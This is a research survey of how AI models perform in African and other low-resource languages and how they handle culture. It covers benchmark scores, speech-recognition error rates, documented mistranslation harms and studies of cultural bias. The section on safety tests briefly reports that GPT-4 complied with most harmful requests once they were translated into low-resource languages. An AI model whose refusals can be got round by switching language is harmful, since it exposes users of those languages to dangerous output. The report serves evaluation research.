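| Language | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Indonesian | 99.4% | 98.6% | 97.1% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 99.2% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
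| Swahili | 99.2% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 93.6% | 87.0% |

On this test the gap has almost closed for the strongest model. It remains substantial for Haiku, the smallest and cheapest model, which a service with little money is most likely to choose. All the models ran at their maximum effort setting, which lets them reason at length before answering. Sonnet 4.6 scored about seven points lower on Global-MMLU with reasoning switched off, so users of a fast, cheap service may see a wider gap than the table shows.

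The table leaves out Igbo and Chichewa (spoken in Malawi and neighbouring countries), although Global-MMLU covers both and they had the two largest gaps for Sonnet 4.6. The 14 languages are the ones OpenAI had professionals translate the questions into, which may be why Anthropic chose them.

The Sonnet 4.6 system card, from early 2026, covers more languages and includes competitors' models. The next table shows how many percentage points each model scored below its own English result.

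| Language | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 6.3 | 7.8 | 16.2 |
| Yoruba | 8.2 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| Somali | 4.4 | 5.2 | 10.6 |
| Hausa | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Amharic | 4.1 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Swahili | 3.8 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Nepali | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

Gaps between languages look larger when expressed as error rates. Sonnet 4.6 answered 7.1% of the English questions wrongly and 23.3% of the Igbo ones, more than three times as many. All three models did better in Amharic than in Yoruba, even though tokenisers split Amharic into very small pieces, so a high token count evidently doesn't prevent a good score.

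One line of models has improved quickly. In Yoruba, Sonnet 4.6 reached 86% of its English score, and Sonnet 5.5 reached 94% later the same year.

Results look worse on tests that cover more languages and tasks. *Where Are We?* (2025) introduced Sahara, a benchmark for African languages, and UBC NLP, a research group at the University of British Columbia, runs its leaderboard. In March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led the leaderboard with 55.7 out of 100, the average of four scores ranging from 18 to 79. The leaderboard has no English results for comparison, so some of the low scores may be due to hard tasks.

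### How the gap has changed since 2024

*IrokoBench* (2024) tested models on exam questions, maths problems and inference problems that people had translated into African languages. The Decoder, a technology news site, put the average performance gap between languages such as English and the African languages at about 45%. On AfroBench-Lite, Ojo and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored over 25 points lower in African languages than in English. GPT-4.1's average gap on the same tasks was 14 points.

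Among open models, the gap fell from 37 points for Gemma 2 to 27 for Gemma 3, both with 27 billion parameters. Ojo and colleagues had reported a gap of over 40 points for the same Gemma 2 model, so differences in prompts and scoring may account for a few points of any change. The improvement is too large and too consistent for those differences to explain all of it.

Public leaderboards can lag behind model releases. In October 2025, McGill NLP's AfroBench website, *How Good are Large Language Models on African Languages?*, still listed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, as the leaders.

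### Word error rates in speech recognition

Many people speak a language that they seldom or never write, so a written test says little about whether they could use a model. A voice service first has to turn speech into text, and every mistake at this stage is passed on to the language model. The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

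If someone says ten words and the software gets two wrong and drops one, the word error rate is 30%. The rate can exceed 100% when the software adds words that no one said, often by repeating a phrase over and over.

In *WaxalNet*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) tested speech recognisers on recordings of people describing pictures in their own words in 19 African languages. The table compares OpenAI's Whisper, Meta's seven-billion-parameter Omnilingual model, and a smaller Omnilingual model that the researchers trained further on each language.

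| Language | Whisper large-v3 | Omnilingual 7B | Smaller Omnilingual, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 117.3% | 34.1% | 25.0% |
| Shona | 110.8% | 25.4% | 21.3% |
| Malagasy | 100.8% | 21.8% | 11.7% |
| Lingala | 78.4% | 35.3% | 30.1% |
| Luganda | Not supported | 31.9% | 11.2% |
| Ikposo (Togo) | Not supported | 84.3% | 69.2% |
| Average of all 19 | | 52.3% | 31.5% |

Even after training, the software got nearly one word in three wrong on average. The most accurate model ran four to five times slower than real time on a single processor thread, which makes it too slow for cheap phones. A faster version got 35.0% of words wrong on average.

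Tests on recordings of people reading aloud can be misleading about how well a model handles spontaneous speech. The large Omnilingual model had an error rate of 12.1% on read Lingala and 35.3% on spontaneous Lingala. For Luganda, however, it did worse on the read recordings.

*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) reports lower error rates on spontaneous speech in 14 languages. The best system, Sahara-v2 (unrelated to the Sahara benchmark), averaged 23.8%, compared with 32.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Its error rate ranged from 6.6% for Kinyarwanda to 39.3% for Luganda. Awobade and colleagues work for the company that makes Sahara-v2. To find faulty recordings, they checked those on which their best-performing model did badly, and they removed about a tenth of two of the collections. They listened to the recordings before removing them, but this procedure could still favour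 their own system.

Word error rates are hard to compare between languages. In Zulu, one wrong letter in *ngiyakuthanda* ("I love you") makes the whole sentence count as wrong, while in English it would affect only one word of three. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (Chen, Adeleke and Downey, 2026) reports a Yoruba test with errors in 79% of words but only 31% of characters, and a rate of 15% when the separate features of each sound were scored. Many of the wrong words were therefore almost right, but a small error can still change the meaning, since Yoruba *ọkọ* means husband, hoe or vehicle depending on the tone. Testers should compare different systems in the same language and ask speakers whether they can understand the transcripts.

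### How many hours of recordings a language needs

CLEAR Global, a language non-profit, compiled experiments in which research teams trained speech recognisers on increasing amounts of transcribed African speech. A team at Sunbird AI in Uganda needed 200 hours of Kinyarwanda to bring Whisper's error rate below 10%. Another model needed 500 hours.

| Language | Hours of training speech | Word error rate |
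|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda (Whisper) | 100 | 10.9% |
| Kinyarwanda (Whisper) | 200 | 9.8% |
| Swahili | 200 | 9.7% |
| Swahili | 400 | 8.8% |
| Zulu | 250 | 16.3% |
| Kikuyu | about 140 | 25.2% |
| Fulani | 120 | 40% |

A curve fitted to all the results suggests that each doubling of the data cuts the error rate by 19.2%. At that pace, halving the error rate takes about 9.5 times as much speech. CLEAR Global calls the curve illustrative, and it overstates the gain for languages that already have a lot of recordings. Doubling the hours from 100 to 200 for Kinyarwanda, or from 200 to 400 for Swahili, cut errors by only about 10%.

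Poor transcripts probably explain much of the trouble with Kikuyu and Fulani. Some Kikuyu recordings had no text, and transcribers had encoded letters such as *ũ* in two different ways. More hours of recordings with transcripts of the same quality would help little. The Kinyarwanda figures come from clear recordings with one speaker and little background noise, so for a telephone service 200 hours is closer to a minimum than a safe amount.

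### Safety tests in a few languages

Developers test whether models refuse dangerous requests, but in far fewer languages than people use. Anthropic ran its standard single-question tests of Sonnet 4.6 in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model gave a harmless response to at least 99.1% of harmful requests in each language. Anthropic ran the harder version of the test only in English. Neither version measured how the model responds in other languages, such as Hausa or Zulu.

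In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into several low-resource languages and found that GPT-4 complied with 79% of them in at least one of those languages, compared with under 1% in English. Developers have had years to fix this, but only a new test in those languages would show whether they have.

A safe model must also give correct answers, as well as refuse bad requests. A mother who asks in Fulani how much paracetamol to give a baby needs the correct dose. Automatic scoring is a poor check on this. In a Kenyan competition that CLEAR Global supported, entrants' programs predicted how clinicians would respond to medical cases, and the organisers scored the predictions by how many words they shared with the real responses. An answer with the wrong dose can share nearly every word with the right one, so clinicians who speak the language have to read the answers.

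### Errors that make a model look better than it is

A developer's list of supported languages does not show how well a model handles them, though people often treat it as proof of support. Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages*, counted 41 African languages that at least some of 20 models supported. Whisper lists Amharic and Shona, but its transcripts of spontaneous speech in both languages contained more errors than the speakers had said words. The amount of text in a language does not measure a model's performance either. The World Bank's article on how well AI speaks people's languages compares speaker numbers with web addresses and includes no test of any model.

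An average can hide poor results in individual languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% on Global-MMLU over 42 languages but gives no figures for each language. The average would be the same if one language scored 60% and the other 41 averaged 94.8%. Regional averages have the same problem, as do averages over tasks, such as the one that combined scores of 18 and 79 on Sahara.

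Most tests also use only the standard form of a language. Fable 5.2's score in Arabic is 99.6% of its English score, but the test is in Modern Standard Arabic, which people learn at school. The score gives little idea of how well the model would handle a Moroccan describing symptoms in the Arabic she speaks at home.

Mixed speech is missing for a similar reason. A Kenyan might say "Nilisend documents jana" ("I sent the documents yesterday"), which puts the English verb "send" inside a Swahili verb form. Dataset builders often discard such sentences as noise. CLEAR Global points out that mixing is normal in African speech and writing, and recommends keeping it in tests. Without it, a speech recogniser can do well on the test but fail with most callers.

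### Documented harm to people

Test scores reveal errors but don't measure how those errors affect people. Most of the best-documented cases of harm involve translation software that predates today's language models, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does now.

Asylum cases provide direct evidence of harm. The news site Rest of World reported in 2023 that a US court had rejected a Pashto-speaking woman's claim because her written statement did not match her interviews. She had said that she went through an event alone, but an automated tool had changed "I" to "we", according to the translator who later checked the statement. This is only one case, and the account comes from someone working on the woman's side.

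Police have also relied on bad translations. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian builder after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". They released him within hours. In a 2018 Kansas case, *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, a judge threw out drug evidence because an officer had used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. Spanish has abundant training data, so a data gap is unlikely to have caused the bad translation, but the officer and the driver still needed an interpreter.

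Evidence on health advice shows that models can produce dangerous text, but the harm to patients is inferred. Breena Taira and colleagues (2021) had native speakers check Google Translate's versions of instructions for patients leaving an emergency department. The meaning was preserved in 94% of the Spanish translations, 90% of the Tagalog and 55% of the Armenian. In one Armenian translation, an instruction to take ibuprofen for pain became an instruction to take an "anti-tank missile". Most of the Tagalog translations were accurate even though Tagalog has very little web text per speaker, so that ratio is an unreliable guide to which patients are at risk.

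The evidence of harm in schools is also indirect. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven programs designed to detect AI writing on 91 English essays by Chinese test-takers. On average, the programs wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. Nobody punished these writers, but a school that trusted the software might have. The study concerns English as a foreign language, so it doesn't show what happens to pupils who use a model in Igbo or Quechua.

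The most serious case is in content moderation. Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had failed to remove hate speech against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. In early 2015 the company had only two reviewers who could read Burmese. Its translation software turned a call to kill Muslims into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". United Nations investigators concluded that social media had contributed to the mass violence of 2017, but nobody can say how much of it better software would have prevented. Facebook could also have hired more Burmese speakers, even without better training data.

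### The extra work that users do

Much of the everyday trouble caused by a poor service never becomes a court case. People rephrase a question, switch to English or check the answer elsewhere. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) use the title phrase for the burden on users when an AI system doesn't suit their language, culture or circumstances. They surveyed 411 AI users, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, and sorted the reported problems into four groups. They could score 385 of the respondents.

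| Problem | Example | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Culture and language | Misunderstands my accent or language | 51.9% |
| Infrastructure | Needs a stronger internet signal | 43.1% |
| Reliability of information | Gives wrong answers or no sources | 33.8% |
| Interaction | I struggle with prompting | 14.0% |

The study measured one kind of extra work, checking answers against other sources. Of the people who reported unreliable information, 91.5% did this, compared with 80.8% of those who didn't report it. People with cultural or language problems were not significantly more likely to check. Those with connection problems checked slightly less. That difference could be chance, or it may be because checking also needs a connection.

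Oyemike and colleagues excluded anyone who had chosen none of the problems they counted, so the result they stress, that every scored respondent had at least one problem, follows from their method. They did not measure how much time or money people lost. They also did not survey users in Britain or the United States, many of whom also check answers and complain about mistakes. The figures therefore can't show how much of the burden comes from gaps in the data.

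The sample probably leaves out the people whom models serve worst. Respondents came mainly through social media, 95% were under 35, and 85% had been to college or university. The questionnaire was only in English and French, so people who read only Swahili, Hausa or Yoruba, or who can't read, could not answer it. A fairer study would interview people aloud in their own language, give them and a group of English speakers the same tasks, and measure how long each group took to get a usable answer.

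## Testing what models know and say about a culture

A model that answers exam questions well in Arabic may still do poorly on questions about everyday life in Morocco. Or it may answer those questions well but default to a Western setting when a prompt doesn't specify one. Tests of "cultural bias" often combine such tendencies in one score, although they can have different causes and need different fixes. It helps to separate a model's knowledge of a culture, its default assumptions, the values expressed in its answers and the way it depicts people.

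| What the test measures | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | What snack do schoolchildren in Australia most often eat? |
| Defaults | Complete this sentence in Arabic: "After the sunset prayer, I'm going with friends to drink …" |
| Expressed values | Would greater respect for authority be good, bad or neither? |
| Depiction | Make a picture of a living room in Italy |

An Australian can mark the snack question right or wrong. The unfinished sentence has many possible endings, so a tester looks at which ones the model is most likely to produce. The question about authority has no correct answer, so researchers compare the model's reply with survey answers from people in different countries. Only someone who knows Italian homes can judge the picture.

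### Everyday knowledge

BLEnD, a test that Junho Myung and colleagues released in 2024, covers topics such as food, school, work and holidays. Native speakers wrote the questions, and local people answered them without search engines or language models. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 33 combinations of language and place and used it in a competition. At least five local people answered the questions for each new combination.

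In the short-answer version, a model's answer has to match one that local people gave. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks from four options that represent different countries. On the new data, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 59.5% of the short answers right and 92.7% of the multiple-choice ones. The top-ranked short-answer entry, which supplied the newer GPT-5.2 with relevant documents, also averaged 59.5%.

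The options give a lot away. A model with only a vague idea of Bulgarian food can still reject a dish that sounds Mexican. On Bulgaria, GPT-4.1 scored 99.2% with options and 57.0% without them, both times in English. These are its short-answer scores for eight places:

| Place (local language) | Asked in English | Asked in the local language |
|---|---|---|
| France (French) | 67.4% | 78.6% |
| Philippines (Tagalog) | 61.2% | 64.4% |
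| Ireland (Irish) | 60.0% | 41.0% |
| Sweden (Swedish) | 59.0% | 61.6% |
| Egypt (Arabic) | 58.2% | 64.6% |
| Japan (Japanese) | 54.0% | 66.4% |
| Sri Lanka (Tamil) | 47.4% | 38.6% |
| Morocco (Arabic) | 43.4% | 31.2% |

The scores don't follow colonial history closely. In English, GPT-4.1 did better on the Philippines, which Spain and then the United States ruled, than on Sweden or Japan. Its highest score, 85.2%, was on Singapore in English. In Tamil, it scored 65.2% on Singapore and 38.6% on Sri Lanka, although Britain ruled both. Singapore is much richer than Sri Lanka and has an unusually large English-language web for its size, so the amount of text about a place is a more likely explanation.

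Comparing the two columns helps to locate a fault. GPT-4.1 could answer many questions about Ireland in English that it failed in Irish, which suggests that it has trouble with the language. For Morocco, it did badly in both languages. Moroccans spell their spoken Arabic in several ways, so a scorer that looks for exact matches will reject some good answers, but that can't explain the low score in English.

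Exact matching makes the absolute scores too low. When one team had people check its system's Persian answers about Iran, the checkers rated it 18 percentage points higher than the scoring software did. A Swede could also give a true answer that would be marked wrong because none of the five Swedish informants had thought of it. On the part of BLEnD that has been public since 2024, by contrast, some teams got every question about China right. The organisers suspect that developers had trained newer models on those questions, so only the new data gives a fair picture.

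*CulturalBench* (2024) shows the effect of the question format more directly, because it asks the same questions in two ways. The easy version offers four options. In the hard version, the model judges each option true or false, and a question counts as correct only if all four judgements are right. OpenAI's o1 scored 89.6% on the easy version and 61.4% on the hard one, while people scored 92.4% on both. For example, a model asked which utensils Chinese people usually use may accept chopsticks and reject spoons, although both are right (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, 2025).

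Newer models still have the same weakness. *CultureForest* (2026) tests reasoning about social norms. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.3% on its easy questions and 57.1% on its hard ones. On the hard questions, the model's scores for its best and worst cultures were almost 80 points apart. On *MSQA* (2026), whose questions were written in each language rather than translated, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 68.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 scored 55.6. Most models scored higher on questions about beliefs than on those about history, cultural symbols or social norms.

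*MSQA* attributes the differences mainly to how much text about a culture a model has probably seen, rather than to how fluent the model is in the language. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) is consistent with this. The older models it tested often knew more about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain, even when they handled Chinese and Hindi badly. A simple division between the West and everyone else would predict the opposite. Colonial rule may still have affected how much text exists about a country, but knowledge scores can't show whether it did.

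Short-answer tests also miss the fault of elaborating on a mistake. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports human grades for 1,415 longer answers that eight models gave to 59 questions. The graders scored the depth and truth of the cultural content separately from the quality of the Igbo and from whether the answer suited the situation. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about five times as high on cultural content as the next best model. Some other answers gave rich detail about the wrong thing, and the graders gave no credit for that detail, though it could easily have impressed a grader who didn't know Igbo culture.

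### Defaults in Arabic sentences

Tarek Naous and colleagues tested models' defaults in *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023). They removed a name, food, drink or other item from sentences that Arabic speakers had posted online, then compared the probabilities that models gave to Arab and Western replacements. The sentence about the sunset prayer is one of theirs. Its context should make an alcoholic drink improbable, because a Muslim who has just prayed is unlikely to be going out for beer.

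The models included GPT-4 and several built for Arabic. According to Plum and colleagues, even the Arabic models often favored Western items, and the stories they generated sometimes stereotyped Arab characters. The results are from 2023, and many of the models were small and old even then.

The closest thing to a replication is the 2025 study by Naous and Xu, who both worked on the original study. They again found a preference for Western names, but ambiguous Arab names such as *makloube* accounted for part of it, which weakens the original interpretation. Anyone repeating the test on current models should choose Arab and Western items that are equally frequent and have only one meaning.

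Colonial-era writing is probably not the main source of this default. Naous and colleagues found that common training sources, including Wikipedia, are poorly suited to building culturally aware Arabic models. Modern Arabic text also often mentions Western films, footballers, brands and cities. A model could learn the default from what Arabs and others have written in the past twenty years.

### Values on the survey map

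The best-known study of values is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023). It compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with answers from 107 countries and territories to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

The researchers asked each model ten of the survey's questions and told it to answer as an average human being. To reduce the effect of wording, they replaced that phrase with nine others, such as "world citizen", for every model except GPT-3. They then placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a standard chart with two axes. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and concern for the environment. The other runs from traditional to secular values. They measured cultural bias as the straight-line distance on the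 map between a model and a country.

With no country in the prompt, GPT-4o came closest to Finland (0.20) and Andorra (0.21) and was furthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a given country. This brought GPT-4o closer to 71% of countries, but the effect varied enormously:

| Country | Distance with no country named | Distance with the country named |
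|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Later papers sometimes oversimplify these results. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) says they show that the models kept Western values whatever country the prompt named, but the figure for Jordan contradicts this. It also places every model in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the map. All five leaned towards self-expression, but on the axis between traditional and secular values, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average and GPT-4-turbo leaned towards tradition.

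Colonial-era text is a poor explanation for GPT-4o's position. Officials and missionaries of that period mostly approved of religion and obedience, so a model that reflected their writing should be nearer the traditional end. Finland never had overseas colonies, and little of the text on the web comes from there. If GPT-4o simply repeated the most common views in its training text, it would probably come closest to the United States or Britain rather than Finland.

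Raters and developers are more plausible sources of a model's values. Of the five models, GPT-3.5-turbo was the first trained with human feedback, and its answers were much more secular than GPT-3's. Tao and colleagues suspect that the raters' own values contributed, but OpenAI also changed other things between the two models. Plum and colleagues describe a comparison of Chinese and American models in which each group partly reflected the values of the place where its developers worked. Developers and raters could explain this difference, but the two groups' training text probably differed too.

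*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a different pattern. When models answered on behalf of many countries, their answers bunched near the middle of almost every scale, while the countries' real scores were spread out. This suggests that the models flatten differences between countries more than they favour any one of them.

### How the answers shift with the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether such results come from the model or from the questionnaire. They put 180 survey questions to five leading models of late 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then changed the format but not the meaning, by reversing the order of the options or having the model reply with an option's number instead of its text.

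On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data was 0.114. Changing the format often shifted a model's average answer by more than that. Listing "very important" last instead of first could therefore change which country a model's answers were closest to.

Khan and colleagues also tested a practical decision. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, then asked models to choose between the two versions. Having the model give reasons first greatly changed its preference between letters with a long-term and a short-term outlook, but barely changed its preference between letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy. A test that is stable on one topic may therefore be unstable on another.

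When told to represent a country, the models did not give answers like those of its people. Depending on the prompt, their answers were on average about two or six times as far from people's answers as the countries were from each other. Averaging may explain part of this gap. If a country's position is an average over many respondents, it will tend to lie near the middle of the scale, while a model that gives a single answer can easily land at an extreme.

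Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently according to nationality, using questions that forced a choice. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for eleven countries and again got a ranking when the scale had no neutral midpoint. When they added one, GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time.

The ranking may be an artefact of forcing an answer, which is how Khan and colleagues see it. Or GPT-4o may have learned to give the neutral reply expected of it but still have a bias that affects its choices when no neutral option exists, such as when someone uses it to help allocate scholarships. Testing the model on such decisions would be more useful than asking about its preferences.

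The same doubt applies to rankings of places. For *The Silicon Gaze* (2026), Francisco Kerche, Matthew Zook and Mark Graham sent ChatGPT more than 20 million queries, many of them asking it to compare two places, such as which has smarter people. Richer places tended to rank higher. Facts could not justify most of these answers, so the model must be drawing on the places' reputations, which are shaped by colonial ideas about race as well as by present wealth and news coverage. The rankings don't show how much each of these influences contributes. They show what users get when they insist on an answer, but many of the differences might disappear if the model could decline to choose.

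The fine distinctions in Tao and colleagues' findings are the least reliable. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 0.45 from Switzerland, but that difference means little if reversing the options can move a model by as much as countries typically differ. A distance of about 4 from Jordan is much less likely to be an accident, and it appeared in all of the GPT-4 models under varied wordings, though those wordings changed only the description of the respondent. Nobody can be sure how stable the map is until someone repeats the ten questions with the options reversed and a different reply format.

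Khan and colleagues write that their work doesn't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid, and they recommend that researchers register their methods before seeing results. Tao and colleagues caution that although people's survey answers have some relation to how they behave, a model's survey answers may not predict the advice it gives in an ordinary conversation.

### Captions for photographs of human zoos

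From the 1870s into the 1930s, and in a few cases later, organisers in Europe and the United States displayed colonised people to the public. Visitors came to see "savages" in imitation villages. Historians call these exhibitions human zoos. *‘We can see a savage’* (Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues, 2025) used photographs of these exhibitions to test how a model depicts colonised people.

The model was version 6 of Midjourney, a commercial image generator that can also describe pictures. The researchers, some of them at the Oxford Internet Institute, looked for photographs that were already widespread online, since these were probably in Midjourney's training data. They tried 134, and Midjourney's moderation filter rejected 34. Of the remaining 100 photographs, 60 showed people from Africa and 95 came from identified exhibitions in Europe or the United States.

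In July 2024 the team generated 20 captions for each photograph. They used postcolonial theory and histories of the exhibitions to list five kinds of harm, and the lead author marked the words and phrases that fitted each kind. The rates come from these 2,000 captions. The team then generated more, 3,839 in all, until they stopped finding new themes.

| Harm | What the coding included | Captions | Share |
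|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | Naming the wrong people or activity, missing the coercion, calling clothes rags | 1,090 | 54.5% |
| Essentialism | Broad labels such as "tribal" or "traditional" | 832 | 41.6% |
| Othering | Calling people exotic, primitive or violent | 568 | 28.4% |
| Infantilisation | Calling adults children, describing captives as playing | 535 | 26.8% |
| Dehumanisation | Describing people as animals, objects or supernatural creatures | 221 | 11.1% |

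At least three kinds of harm appeared in 202 captions (10.1%). In 1905 a game hunter took a group of Congolese people to London, and half of them died during the exhibitions. Captions for a photograph of six of the group described adults as children and the hunter as their caretaker or teacher. In Brussels in 1958, a white crowd fed a Congolese girl over a fence, and one caption presented the scene as inclusive.

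The 221 dehumanising captions in 2,000 are a serious failure for a commercial product, and no control group is needed to see that they are degrading. The 54.5% rate of cultural erasure is harder to interpret. It includes a caption that misidentifies people from New Caledonia as Africans and one that describes a forced performance as a wedding. An image model could make either mistake simply because it lacks the relevant knowledge, and it might do as badly with photographs of Norwegian farmers. Captions for photographs of Europeans from the same decades, coded by someone who didn't know the purpose of the study, would show how much of the 54.5% is specific to colonised people.

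Alenichev and colleagues call the pattern a "colonial gaze" and point to close parallels between the model's captions and what organisers and newspapers wrote at the time. In one case, the model's captions for a 1901 photograph from Buffalo resembled the original caption, with words such as "savages", but the original was printed on the picture and the model seems to have read it. Seventeen of the 100 images had legible text of this kind, so the other 83 are better evidence of the pattern.

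Modern users are another possible source. Some captions contained settings that Midjourney users type, such as the picture's shape, so the model probably learned partly from users' prompts. Captions that turned people into satyrs or aliens look more like requests for fantasy art than anything in a colonial archive. Old ideas could still have reached the model this way, since users have absorbed them from films, comics and school books. Alenichev and colleagues acknowledge they can only speculate about the route from the exhibitions to the captions. They also call the coding unavoidably subjective, especially for othering and infantilisation.

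### Stereotypes that enter when software rewrites a prompt

Commercial image generators often use a language model to rewrite a user's prompt with more detail before they make the picture. The user usually cannot see the new text or switch this step off. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) studied this step in OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and in Google's Imagen 4.

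They wrote 280 prompts for everyday scenes, such as a living room. Each went in once in English without a place, and again for 31 combinations of language and place, for example in Italian with "in Italy" added. They then measured how much the place changed the rewritten prompt:

markedness = 1 − similarity in meaning between the rewritten prompts with and without the place

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by Britain. Finland had the highest, at up to 0.47, and Middle Eastern and North African places were nearly as high. So when a user names no place, the systems tend to write something close to an American scene. Some of the difference may come from translation, because the prompts for the United States and Britain were in English, as were those that named no place.

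A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a Finnish living room should look different from an American one. Urman and colleagues also measured flattening, which is high when the software adds the same few words to prompts on every subject. In their abstract, they describe non-Western and non-Anglophone places as the ones harmed, but Switzerland and the Nordic countries had the highest flattening scores. Words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in prompts about politics and advertising. For the places with the most flattening, 77% to 96% of the prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive words.

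Colonial history can't be necessary for flattening if Switzerland is flattened most, but it could still affect what a stereotype contains. The software gave Egypt pyramids and pharaohs, Saudi Arabia deserts and Mexico sombreros. Nineteenth-century Europeans were more interested in ancient Egypt than in the Egyptians of their own time, but modern travel brochures have the same emphasis. Swiss fondue and Mexican sombreros suggest that tourism is enough to produce the pattern.

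To test whether the rewriting causes stereotyped pictures, Urman and colleagues gave both original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that don't rewrite prompts themselves. Only the rewritten prompts made kangaroos typical of the Australian pictures, and cobblestones and pubs typical of the British ones. India was a partial exception, because the image models added bindis and curry even with the original prompts, while the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. This main experiment covered only the United States, Britain, Australia and India, and the wider benchmark has little from sub-Saharan Africa. The experiment does show that part of the bias can enter after training, so a developer could remove that part without new data.

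People from the cultures depicted often suspect that the images have deeper causes. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), participants linked the images they disliked to Western training data, and the study records the phrase "colonial inheritance" for the way such images make former colonies look inferior. Their testimony is good evidence of how the images strike people, but participants could not check where an image came from. In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), South Asians also objected to images that ignored differences within the region. One Indian participant complained that "one small layer" of the culture stood for all of it. Powerful groups within South Asia produced some of those images, so removing Western pictures from the training data would not be enough.

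### Traditional medicine in Africa Health Check

*Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested medical language models on a collection of African herbal treatments, using multiple-choice questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences. Without cultural context in the prompt, the models kept choosing Western treatments, a tendency that could affect what patients are told. Adding that context reduced the tendency, by more in some models than in others.

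*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* cites the study alongside an old, often repeated estimate that about 80% of Africans rely on traditional herbal medicine for primary care. Even if the true figure is far lower, many patients use herbs, and a model that doesn't account for this can give poor advice. It may overlook a plant that interacts with a prescribed drug, or recommend a medicine that the nearest clinic doesn't stock.

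A model's preference for Western treatment can be medically justified. A child with severe malaria needs tested drugs urgently, whatever the family normally uses. A good test would separate the questions of which plant people use for an illness, whether it works, and what a patient should do now. A model can lack information about the plant and still give the safest advice, or it can describe the plant accurately but recommend it when it would do harm.

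Cultural context in a prompt can also mislead a model. *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026) describes a test of whether adding details such as Ramadan fasting to patients' stories would lead models away from the correct diagnosis, and reports that accuracy fell. A developer who tries to correct a model's default cultural assumptions by telling it to always consider culture may therefore make its diagnoses worse.

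The colonial explanation is plausible here, since several colonial governments restricted healers and built health services on European medicine. Another possible explanation is the modern medical literature, which is enormous, mostly in English, and mostly about drugs that have gone through trials. *TreeProbe* (2026) reports that models that lack an understanding of Tibetan medicine tend to default to Western medicine or traditional Chinese medicine. Since Chinese medicine isn't a European import, the models seem to default to whichever large tradition is closest in their training text.

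### Common errors in cultural tests

Most tests use nationality as a stand-in for culture. Plum and colleagues cite a survey of more than 90 papers on culture and language models, none of which explicitly defined "culture". A question about "Nigerian" weddings has no single answer for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba families. BLEnD does better by separating, for example, northern Nigeria from the rest of the country, but labels can still be wrong. Ousidhoum and colleagues list the data from West Java as Javanese, but its language code is "su", for Sundanese, the main language of that province.

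Using too few informants is a related problem. Suppose 60% of people in a town eat rice for breakfast and 40% eat bread. A test with one informant will record bread as the correct answer 40% of the time. A majority vote lowers that to 32% with five informants and about 15% with 25. Adding informants won't help if they are all students from the capital. Testers should report how far their informants agreed and accept several answers where practice varies.

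Models can also score well by relying on stereotypes. In BLEnD's multiple-choice version, the correct option is the one that most local informants gave, so guessing what is typical of a country raises a model's score. The team that came third instructed its model to favour nationally prominent customs where regions differ. This is sensible for the competition, but it would give a user from one of those regions the wrong answer. A simple check is to include questions on which the stereotype is false or incomplete, as with Chinese people and spoons, and to report those results separately.

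## What happens when model output becomes the record

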